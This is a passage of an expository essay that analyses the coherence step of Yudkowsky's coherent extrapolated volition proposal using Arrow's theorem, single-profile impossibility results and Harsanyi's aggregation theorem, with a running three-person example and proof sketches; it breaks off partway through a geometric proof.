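# Social choice impossibility theorems and the coherence step of coherent extrapolated volition

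## The 2004 proposal and the terms needed to analyse it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should do if its builders can give it any goal they choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, compare the results across humankind, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky preferred this to writing moral principles into the AI because he expected to get several of any ten principles wrong.

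Social choice theory studies how to draw one decision from the wishes of many people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the 18th century, and it took off in the 20th with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Its best-known theorems are impossibility results. Each shows that no decision procedure can meet all of a few conditions that look reasonable individually. An AI that combines the wishes of billions of people needs a procedure for doing so, and some of these theorems may apply to that procedure.

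Yudkowsky announced the essay in June 2004 under its first title, "Collective Volition", and told readers that it "isn't technical" (*Update to Friendly AI theory*, 2004). He did not write it with the impossibility theorems in mind, so anyone who wants to apply one must first translate his prose into formal terms, and there is more than one way to do that.

### Volition and extrapolation

Yudkowsky's basic distinction is between a decision and a volition. For example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

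Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition. In the example of the boxes it corrects one mistaken belief, but Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to ask what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. He illustrates the third of these changes with Fred, who decides to murder Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts other people. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

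The phrase "grown up farther together" matters most for combining wishes. It means that the AI should extrapolate how people would influence one another, rather than how each would develop alone. The wishes it compares have therefore already been shaped by simulated argument and example. If they agree, some of that agreement will have formed before the comparison starts.

Three quantities describe how well an extrapolation has gone:

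- Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, that person's volition about the banana is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person who would not want the banana on getting it, and would complain indignantly on not getting it, has a muddled volition.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance the person would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

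Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

### The coherence rule

Once the AI has a volition for each person, it has to compare them to decide where it may act. This comparison is called the coherence step. In a remark that appears in the *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that those wishes are bound to agree.

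Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement, not countered by strong disagreement, between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the matter in question. Coherence increases as more people actively agree and decreases as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition reduces it less. It also increases when people support their wishes more strongly, "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Indifferent people seem to count on neither side, since he specifies active agreement and active disagreement.

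Yudkowsky denied that coherence was a simple majority vote. A strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity, he wrote, might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%. To counter here means to stop the 60% from getting their way, and nothing in the example implies that the AI then does what the 10% want. This fits his rule that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

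A second set of rules ties the amount of agreement required to the kind of action. Yudkowsky pictured humankind's possible futures as a space that the AI can cut into slices. The AI needs relatively little consensus to rule out a narrow slice, meaning to prevent some specific thing, and the warning may come from quite distant future selves. It needs a great deal of consensus to steer humanity into a narrow slice. Yudkowsky does not draw this inference himself, but the two rules can be written as one, in which the consensus required grows with the share of possible futures that the action removes. Preventing one specific outcome leaves nearly all futures open, while bringing one about closes nearly all of them.

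As distance, muddle and spread increase, the case for doing something also weakens faster than the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky supposed an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

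Where the course of humankind is not predictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a site of explanatory articles, gives a fuller illustration. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while their wishes about pizza toppings remain scattered. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with toppings. Disagreement on some questions is therefore harmless, but the restatement treats a lack of agreement on any question as a sign that the programmers defined extrapolation badly. In the 2004 essay, however, Yudkowsky accepted that "humanity wants nothing in this sense" could be the true answer, and he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, if it met too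 much spread and muddle.

### No formula, and a demotion

Yudkowsky gave no formula for calculating the level of coherence from the number of people on each side, the strength of their wishes and the degree of muddle, and he did not set a level above which the AI may act.

The other percentages in the essay do not supply one. Yudkowsky suggests that, for writing the AI's successor, it might be enough to predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposition. In reply to the fear of a tyranny of the majority, he asks whether readers are sure they don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority. He also concedes that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent block and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, and calls this "a real possibility". This is hard to reconcile with the rule that blocking should be easy. The 20% would presumably object strongly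 and without muddle, and in the earlier example 10% were enough to block. The two passages are compatible if the 80% also feel strongly, or if the later passage no longer assumes the blocking rule.

There is some reason to think the second. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules while writing, and left both the rules and the change in the published text. He had come to distinguish two jobs that CEV might do. It could be the initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs, meant to find out what procedure people would prefer instead. Or it could be a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement of the world. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the second job. He called them auxiliary dynamics, which "might make an appearance" in the initial dynamic only if they did not clog it.

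His reason was that a rule requiring wide agreement is also hard to replace. If people can replace the programmers' first procedure only by compromising with everyone who objects, a poor first procedure may last indefinitely. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, and he rejected any version that would "require unrealistic unanimity" before people could move to better rules. Social choice theory has its own literature on letting the volitions being combined rewrite the rule that combines them.

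So a theorem about the coherence rule does not automatically apply to the proposal as Yudkowsky left it in 2004. The rule is still relevant, however, because the initial dynamic needs some test of what counts as a strong enough win, and that test is itself a way of combining wishes. The idea of acting only on agreement also remained central to the restatement on Arbital, despite the rule's demotion. The restatement also presents CEV as too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI.

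### Profiles, preferences and utilities

The formal study of such a rule begins with a profile, a list of each group member's preferences. For CEV, the natural profile contains one extrapolated volition for each living human being. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a result for the group. The glossary of *Social Choice Theory* in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science describes this result as a "collective preference", which may or may not inherit the properties of the individual preferences. For example, a group may have no consistent ranking even when each of its members has one. Other theorists let the rule return a choice, either a single outcome or a set of acceptable ones.

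Treating the extrapolated volitions as one profile simplifies the proposal. Yudkowsky expected the AI to arrive at a spread-out range of possibilities, which is formally a probability distribution over many profiles. The theorems take a single profile as given, so they describe the problem the AI would face if extrapolation had worked perfectly, and spread can only make that problem harder.

Ordinal preferences only rank outcomes. If someone ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, the ranking doesn't show whether *y* is nearly as good as *x* or nearly as bad as *z*. Cardinal preferences also include the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes on one person's scale.

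Some people's preferences do not even form a ranking. The Arbital restatement discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ordering of the three toppings fits these preferences. The restatement suggests several ways to help such a person, including offering all three toppings at once to see which one they take, or working out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. The AI must resolve the cycle in some way before it can apply an aggregation rule that requires rankings.

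The standard way to obtain cardinal preferences goes through lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is any prospect that gives each outcome a stated probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain consistency conditions, then numbers called utilities can describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general form of the result. There is a utility function *u* such that the person ranks lottery *L*₁ at least as high as lottery *L*₂ exactly when

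EU(*L*₁) ≥ EU(*L*₂),

where EU, the expected utility of a lottery, is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: one may multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and add a constant, and the new numbers describe the same preferences. The zero and the unit are thus arbitrary, much as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

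The running example has three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*, which are courses the AI could take. The utilities are those of each person's extrapolated volition.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

By convention, each person's best outcome has utility 1 and their worst has utility 0. The middle number measures where the third outcome falls between them. Ana's 0.6 means that she is indifferent between having *y* for certain and a lottery that gives her *x* with probability 0.6 and *z* with probability 0.4. Ben is indifferent between *z* and a lottery with a 20% chance of *y* and an 80% chance of *x*. Chloe is indifferent between *x* and a coin toss between *z* and *y*. Replacing Ana's numbers with 15, 11 and 5 would represent the same preferences, because the gap between *x* and *y*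 would still be four tenths of the gap between *x* and *z*. If we keep only the order, Ana ranks the outcomes *x*, *y*, *z*; Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*; and Chloe ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*.

The table assumes more than Yudkowsky did. In *Re: Collective Volition*, an email about the proposal sent to the SL4 mailing list on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that human beings "aren't expected utility maximizers". He regarded a person as a process that produces decisions, and a utility function as one of several possible summaries of those decisions. The AI therefore had to work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, which includes what it would want as a special case. That puts CEV closer to aggregation rules that return a choice than to rules that return a complete group ranking, though the email does not discuss aggregation rules. Extrapolation might remove people's inconsistencies and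 leave them with utilities, but that is a further assumption about how extrapolation turns out.

These utilities may also not measure what the coherence rule calls strength. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. Arrow had gone further in 1951 and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Chloe's 0.5, for example, may show that she likes *x* about half as much as *z*, counting from *y*. It may equally show that she cares little for *x* but dislikes gambling, and so accepts it in preference to a coin toss. Yudkowsky measured strength by emotion and settled philosophy, neither of which is a fact about how a person gambles. Using the numbers in the table as strengths therefore goes beyond what he proposed, although it is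 usual in the formal literature and he offered no measure precise enough to calculate with.

### Three readings of "act only where volitions cohere"

The 2004 text supports at least three different rules.

On the strictest reading, the AI acts only if everyone agrees. The Arbital restatement gives this reading some support, since it recommends doing what people would "all predictably agree on". In the example, Ana, Ben and Chloe split two to one on every pair of outcomes, so a unanimity rule would not let the AI choose between any of them. The problem is much worse with billions of people, because a single dissenting volition could block any action. Yudkowsky probably did not mean this literally, since he complains about unrealistic unanimity and defines coherence as agreement between "many" volitions. The reading is still useful as a limiting case, and much of the formal literature concerns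 it.

A supermajority threshold is less demanding than unanimity. The AI prefers one outcome to another if at least a fixed share of people do, and the share can be higher for steering than for preventing. This fits the passages about 80% and 95% majorities, and the Arbital summary, in which the AI acts to the extent that "most existing humans" would want the same things. Suppose Ana and Chloe prefer *x* to *y*, and Ben prefers *y* to *x*. With a threshold of two thirds, the AI prefers *x*, but with only three people any higher threshold requires unanimity. A threshold cannot reproduce the example of the 60% and the 10%, because it gives a strong objection the same weight as a weak one.

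That example requires a weighted balance of strengths. We add up each side's gaps in utility between the two outcomes, and the AI acts only if one side is ahead by more than some margin. If only numbers multiplied by strength mattered, 10% of humanity could match 60% by caring six times as much on average. If muddle halved the force of the larger group's preference, caring three times as much would be enough. Between *x* and *y*, Ana's gap is 0.4 and Chloe's is 0.5, a total of 0.9 in favour of *x*, while Ben's gap is 1 in favour of *y*. Ben therefore outweighs the other two by 0.1. If the required margin is 0.3, the AI does nothing, so Ben, like the 10%, has countered the majority without getting his own way.

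This reading fits the text best, and the restatement uses it. According to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if hardly anyone else gains much from it. Arbital mentions Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model as the mechanism, in which each party has limited influence and may use much of it on the decisions it cares about most. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one version of the model, where bargaining starts from the prospect that a randomly chosen party becomes dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wish to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good, that group could demand the entire future in exchange for holding back. A rule that weighs preferences by strength also gives weight to malicious preferences, unless something in its design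 prevents this. The rule also needs a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which the utilities do not supply. Halving all of Ben's utilities leaves every choice he would make unchanged but tips the balance between *x* and *y* to *x*.

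## 1951: Arrow's theorem and whether it reaches extrapolated wishes

### The majority cycle

Suppose the AI compares *x*, *y* and *z* in pairs and prefers whichever outcome two thirds of the volitions favor. Ana and Chloe prefer *x* to *y*, Ana and Ben prefer *y* to *z*, and Ben and Chloe prefer *z* to *x*. The group therefore prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so it has no best outcome, although each member has one. Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

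An AI that acted on each of these preferences would never settle on an option. It would move from *y* to *x*, from *x* to *z*, and from *z* back to *y*, each time with the support of two people out of three. If it narrowed the options down in stages instead, the result would depend on the order of the stages. If it chose first within the pairs *x*, *y* and *y*, *z*, and then between the winners *x* and *y*, it would end with *x*. If it started with the pairs *x*, *z* and *y*, *z*, and then chose between *z* and *y*, it would end with *y*.

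A stricter threshold makes cycles harder to produce but does not rule them out. A consistent ranking cannot include every link in a cycle, so in a cycle of *m* outcomes each person supports at most *m* − 1 of the *m* links. At least one link therefore has the support of no more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people. A threshold above two thirds thus prevents cycles among three outcomes. A threshold of 95% prevents them among nineteen outcomes, but not among twenty. For example, humanity might split into twenty equal blocs that rank the same twenty outcomes in the same circular order, each starting from a different outcome. Nineteen of the twenty blocs would then support each link, which meets the 95% threshold. Wishes are unlikely to be staggered so neatly, but an AI that compares possible futures will have far more than twenty outcomes to consider.

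### The theorem

Condorcet and his successors examined particular voting methods. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any method of combining individual tastes could make the community's behaviour rational while also being satisfactory in other ways. He developed his negative answer in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the form that is now standard. Take a finite group of people and a fixed set of at least three outcomes. No aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

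- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that for any two outcomes the group either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the group ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it ranks *x* at least as high as *z*.
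- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, the group ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences are the group's strict preferences in every profile.

### A proof by decisive coalitions

A coalition is decisive if the group prefers one outcome to another whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The proof first shows that a coalition that wins once against everyone else is decisive on all questions. It then shows that decisive coalitions can always be made smaller, until only one person is left.

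For the first step, suppose that the members of some coalition prefer *a* to *b*, everyone else prefers *b* to *a*, and the group prefers *a* to *b*. By independence, the group prefers *a* to *b* in every profile where people divide over the pair in this way. Now take any third outcome *c*, and a profile in which the members rank *a* above *b* above *c*, while everyone else ranks *b* above both *a* and *c*. The group prefers *a* to *b* because people divide over that pair as before, and *b* to *c* because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers *a* to *c*. This holds however the outsiders rank *a* against *c*, so by independence the group prefers *a* to *c* whenever all the members do. A mirror-image argument, with *c* at the top of the members' rankings, shows that the group also prefers *c* to *b* whenever all the members do. Repeating these two arguments extends the result to every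 pair of outcomes.

For the second step, note that the whole group is decisive, by the Pareto condition. Because the group is finite, some decisive coalition is at least as small as any other. Suppose it has two or more members. Split it into two parts, and let Ana stand for the first part, Chloe for the second, and Ben for everyone outside the coalition, if there is anyone. By unrestricted domain, the rule must handle the profile in which they have the rankings of the running example. Ana and Chloe both prefer *x* to *y*, and together they are decisive, so the group prefers *x* to *y*. There are two possibilities for *x* and *z*:

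- The group prefers *x* to *z*. Only Ana does, so she has won against everyone else, and by the first step her part of the coalition is decisive without Chloe's.
- The group does not prefer *x* to *z*. By completeness it ranks *z* at least as high as *x*, and since it prefers *x* to *y*, it also prefers *z* to *y*. Only Chloe does, so her part is decisive without Ana's.

Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. The smallest decisive coalition therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

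### The conditions and the coherence step

Yudkowsky did not compare his rule with these conditions, so whether it meets them is a matter of inference from his text.

Three people can rank three outcomes in 2,197 different combinations, because each person has 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed. Arrow wanted a rule that could handle every combination, because someone who chooses the rule before learning people's tastes needs one that works for any tastes. The programmers of an initial dynamic are in that position because they must write it before the AI has extrapolated anybody's volition. But if extrapolation reliably narrowed what people want, most of the combinations would never arise. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that even a modest restriction on preferences can make majority voting work. Suppose people agree on how to line up the outcomes, for instance from the slowest pace of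 change to the fastest, and each person likes an outcome less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of people, majority voting on pairs then always produces a ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top.

Whether informed discussion brings wishes into such an order is an empirical question. Discussion would have to narrow them thoroughly, because the proof needs only three outcomes that people can rank in any order. If wishes converged on everything except three such outcomes, a rule that met the other conditions would still have a dictator over those three. Muddled volitions don't help either, because they add inputs that are not rankings but the rule must still handle the inputs that are.

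Completeness is the condition that the coherence step most plainly gives up, since the AI leaves options open where wishes do not cohere. Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them as equal. If the group is only Ana and Chloe, they agree that *x* is better than *y* but disagree about where *z* belongs. If we record their disagreements as ties, *z* is level with both *x* and *y* although *x* is above *y*, which no transitive ranking allows. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, use the same pair of rankings to show how majority rule between two people violates transitivity. If we instead leave the disputed pairs unranked, the result is consistent. Arrow's proof also cannot proceed, because its second possibility assumes that a group which does not prefer *x* to *z* must rank *z* at least as high as *x*.

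Arrow wanted a full ranking so that the group could choose rationally from any set of outcomes. Yudkowsky may not have needed one, because he guessed that people would want the AI to satisfice, which means finding something good enough rather than the best, and to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than decide its future. However, if the AI has no ranking between *x* and *z* and so does nothing, that also has consequences, because people are left with whatever would have happened anyway. There are also impossibility theorems for rules that don't have to produce a full ranking.

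CEV seems to satisfy the Pareto condition, because unanimous and unmuddled agreement is the strongest coherence possible, but there are two small exceptions. If the AI acts only when one side leads by a sufficient margin, it will ignore an improvement that everyone wants only slightly. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would decline to help with some things even if people wanted them coherently, and he thought it proper for CEV to decline too. Neither exception is an attractive way out of the theorem, since a proposal meant to give people what they want can hardly override unanimous wishes routinely. Giving up non-dictatorship would not suit Yudkowsky either, because he held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

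Independence is harder to keep. Two profiles may contain the same people with the same preferences between two outcomes, and differ only in how strong those preferences are. Independence then requires the same verdict in both, but a rule that lets a strong 10% counter a weak 60% may give different verdicts. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, prove that independence combines two demands. The rule must use only the order of each person's preferences, so it may not measure their strength or compare it between people. The rule must also ignore how people feel about outcomes outside the pair.

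Adding up strengths violates the first demand and can also violate the second. In the running example, Ben outweighs Ana and Chloe on *x* and *y* by 0.1. Suppose Ana's opinion of *z* rises until she likes it as much as *y*. Both are now her worst outcomes, so by convention they have utility 0, and her gap between *x* and *y* grows from 0.4 to 1. She and Chloe now have 1.5 against Ben's 1. The AI now prefers *x* to *y*, even if it requires a margin of 0.3, although nobody has changed their mind about *x* or *y*.

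Arrow later defended the independence condition on the grounds that society can observe preferences among available outcomes but not among unavailable ones. This defence has little force for an AI that might work from a complete readout of a person's brain state, as Yudkowsky imagined. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, joins many others in considering the condition an unfortunate idea, and blames it on an unreflective use of logical positivism, the doctrine that only what can be observed is meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have offered surprisingly little to justify the condition. Another defence is that independence makes it harder for voters to gain by misreporting their preferences, a problem that Gibbard's theorems address.

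### A procedure that runs once

A more basic objection is that Arrow's theorem depends on comparing different profiles, both in the independence condition and repeatedly in the proof, while CEV has only one humankind to extrapolate. If the AI combines people's wishes only once, it may seem irrelevant how it would have combined different wishes.

Economists raised the same objection soon after Arrow's book appeared. Ian Little argued in 1952 that when tastes change we have a new world and a new order, but we need not require the change in the order to correspond to the change in the world. Paul Samuelson defended the social welfare function that Abram Bergson had introduced in 1938, which assigns a level of welfare to each state of society, given people's preferences. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that Bergson needed just one of the 2,197 patterns: "It could be any one, but it is only one."

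His critics replied that if the profile could be any one, the function must have an answer for each, which makes it a rule for many profiles. Amartya Sen made this point in 1977, and Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the number of profiles was a "red herring". They think the real disagreement was over whether the answers for different profiles must be consistent with one another, which Arrow assumed and Bergson and Samuelson did not.

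The reply also applies to CEV, because its programmers would write the rule before knowing the profile. The AI would probably have to handle more than one profile anyway. Spread already leaves it with a range of possible profiles. Yudkowsky would also have let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation to find a version in which wishes cohere. If the whole attempt failed, he thought the programmers might try about three designs before admitting incompetence. Each variation gives a new profile for the same people, and each later round in which the dynamic rewrites itself may do the same.

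Even if the AI meets several profiles, there must be some further reason for independence to hold between them. One possible reason is error. Suppose two extrapolations differ only in what people think of *z*, and the AI cannot tell which is right. If the rule satisfies independence, this uncertainty does not affect its ranking of *x* and *y*. If the rule rescales everyone's utilities, as in the case of Ana's changed opinion, a mistake about *z* can reverse that ranking. On the other hand, what Ana thinks of *z* may be evidence of how much the difference between *x* and *y* matters to her, and a rule that satisfies independence ignores that evidence. The choice depends on how far the designers trust the AI's estimates of preference strength, not on how many times the procedure runs. The objection is therefore stronger as a challenge to independence than as a point about the number of profiles,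 and as a challenge to independence it would stand even if the AI met thousands of them.

Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example of a method that becomes possible without independence. Several people must divide a bundle of goods. For each person, the method finds the fraction of the whole bundle that they would like as much as the share they receive. It then rates the division by the smallest of these fractions. The method uses only the order of each person's preferences, treats everyone alike, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. It violates independence because its comparison of two divisions depends on how people rank fractions of the bundle that may occur in neither. An AI could copy it only if there were a common yardstick, like the bundle, that everyone wanted more of. Wishes about the future of humankind may not have one.

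### Impossibility on a single profile

In the 1970s several economists answered Samuelson by proving impossibility theorems that use only one preference profile. Parks (1976) published one in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently published another the same year. Pollak (1979) stated the result more clearly in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*.

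With only one profile, independence holds trivially, so these theorems replace it with neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of outcomes alike if people divide over both in exactly the same way. This is a natural replacement because, as Fleurbaey and Mongin point out, the first step of Arrow's proof in effect establishes neutrality. The theorems also require the profile to be diverse. In Pollak's version, for every combination of rankings that the group's members could give three imaginary outcomes, there must be three actual outcomes that they rank that way. Given neutrality, diversity, weak Pareto and a complete and transitive group ranking, there is a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

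The impossibility result depends on the diversity condition. For the running example's profile alone, the AI can rank *x*, *y* and *z* equally. This ranking is complete, transitive and neutral. It has no dictator, and it overrides no unanimous preference because there is none.

Adding one more outcome is enough to rule this solution out. Let *w* be the same as *x* but a day late, so that everybody ranks *w* immediately below *x*. By Pareto, the group prefers *x* to *w*. If *x* and *z* were level, *w* and *z* would have to be level too, since people divide over them in the same way, and by transitivity *x* would be level with *w*. The group must therefore prefer either *x* or *z*, and by the same reasoning either *x* or *y*. That leaves three cases:

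- If it prefers *x* to *z*, Ana wins against both of the others.
- If it prefers *z* to *x* and *y* to *x*, Ben wins alone on *y* against *x*.
- If it prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*, it must prefer *z* to *y*, and Chloe wins alone.

Feldman and Serrano strengthen neutrality slightly, so that a victory on one pair also applies to any other pair with at least as much support and no more opposition. Under that condition, a person who wins alone on this pair wins on every pair.

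Feldman and Serrano calculate that Pollak's diversity condition requires 6ⁿ⁻¹ different patterns of preference for *n* people, even without ties, and report that Parks needed at least 3ⁿ outcomes. For eight billion people, 3ⁿ has nearly four billion digits. But Feldman and Serrano also prove that a much weaker condition is enough, one that requires a cyclic pattern only for each coalition that is actually decisive. An AI that distinguishes outcomes finely will easily find slightly worse versions of each, like *w*, so the four-outcome case is not far-fetched. With billions of people, though, the winner in such a case is a bloc, and the argument can reduce it to one person only if its members disagree among themselves in the same cyclic way.

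If extrapolation leaves large blocs that agree about everything, the argument goes no further, and its "dictators" may be harmless. On a single profile, a dictator is anyone whose strict preferences all match the group's. Aanund Hylland observed that such a person may simply have been on the winning side every time. In a committee of five where three members agree on everything, majority rule makes all three dictators in this sense.

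Samuelson attacked neutrality. Suppose two people each want as many as possible of 100 chocolates, and one of them has all 100. Many observers would approve of moving one chocolate to the other person. But the recipient would favor and the owner would oppose moving all 100, just as they would moving one, so neutrality requires those observers to approve of moving all 100 too. Feldman and Serrano reply that one can decline to approve of the first transfer. They add that majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that counts preferences without weighing them.

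Neutrality is easier to defend for CEV than for welfare economics. Samuelson's observers can appeal to a judgement that equality matters, but Yudkowsky refused to write such judgements into the initial dynamic and left even inalienable rights for the extrapolated volitions to decide. Without a judgement about which outcomes matter, the programmers have fewer grounds for treating two issues differently when people divide over them in similar ways.

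His coherence rule is nevertheless not neutral. It considers how strongly people want something, so the AI could approve the first transfer because a person with no chocolates wants one badly, and stop well before the hundredth. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so two proposals with the same supporters and opponents can have different outcomes. Both features belong to the rules that Yudkowsky demoted. An initial dynamic that only counted the people on each side would be neutral, and if it also had to rank all outcomes, the single-profile theorems would apply to it whenever the profile was diverse enough.

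### The three readings after Arrow

A unanimity rule meets every one of Arrow's conditions except completeness. The preferences it produces cannot cycle, because each person's own ranking would then have to cycle too. The theorem therefore does not rule out this reading, but an AI that followed it would do nothing for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

A supermajority threshold is the most vulnerable option. It too can leave some outcomes unranked, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the rankings it does give may be inconsistent. Any threshold short of unanimity allows cycles once there are enough people and outcomes. The designers could tell the AI to give no ranking whenever it finds a cycle, but that would violate independence, because whether *x* and *y* are part of a cycle depends on what people think of *z*.

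The weighted balance escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses strength of preference, which independence forbids. If the scale is fixed, it also cannot cycle, because totals always form a ranking. In the running example, the utilities add up to 1.5 for *x*, 1.6 for *y* and 1.2 for *z*. If the AI requires a lead of more than 0.2, it ranks both *x* and *y* above *z* but does not rank *x* and *y* against each other.

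But discounting muddled preferences can bring cycles back. Suppose Ana and Ben are muddled about *y* and *z* but clear about everything else, and the AI halves muddled preferences. Their combined support for *y* over *z* falls from 1.4 to 0.7, which is less than Chloe's support of 1 for *z* over *y*. If no margin is required, the group now prefers *y* to *x*, *x* to *z*, and *z* to *y*. To keep this reading consistent, the designers would have to discount muddle in a way that does not vary from pair to pair. They would also need a reason to think that Ana's utilities can be added to Ben's, which Arrow denied.

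## 1955: Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of utilities

The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955 that depends on lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. An AI can rarely be sure how its actions will turn out, so it needs preferences among lotteries as well as among *x*, *y* and *z*. Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences among lotteries respect unanimity and are consistent in the way decision theorists usually expect of one person, they must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

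### The theorem

The consistency conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a version with four. Completeness and transitivity mean the same as in Arrow's theorem, except that they now apply to lotteries. The other two are:

- Lottery independence: if one lottery is better than another, it remains better after we mix the same chance of some third lottery into both.
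- Continuity: if *L*₁ is better than *L*₂ and *L*₂ is better than *L*₃, then some gamble between *L*₁ and *L*₃ is better than *L*₂, and some other gamble between them is worse. No prize is so good that any chance of it, however small, is worth any risk.

Lottery independence is not Arrow's independence condition. It compares different lotteries while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition compares different profiles.

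Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms, so that person *i* has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function *u*ᵢ. Suppose the group's preferences satisfy them too, with utility function *W*. Finally, assume Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then there are numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

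The constant *b* doesn't affect any choice, so for given individual utilities, the choice depends only on the weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. From 1979 onward, economists found that problems arise when people's beliefs differ.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. For example, a group that always wanted the opposite of what its members want would satisfy it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out which stronger conditions exclude this. If the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, the weights can all be zero or more. Strong Pareto also requires the group to strictly prefer the first lottery when everyone ranks it at least as high and at least one person strictly prefers it. The weights can then all be positive. They are unique, apart from a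 common multiplier, if for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

### A geometric proof

The proof is short if we picture each lottery as a point. With only Ana and Ben, we plot Ana's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Outcome *x* lies at (1, 0), *y* at (0.6, 1) and *z* at (0, 0.2). Expected utility is an average, so a fair coin toss between *x* and *y* lies halfway between their points, at (0.8, 0.5). The lotteries over the three outcomes therefore fill the triangle with corners *x*, *y* and *z*.

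With *n* people, each lottery has a point with *n* coordinates, one for each person's expected utility. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If two lotteries have the same point, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. The group's expected utility is therefore a function *f* of the point alone.
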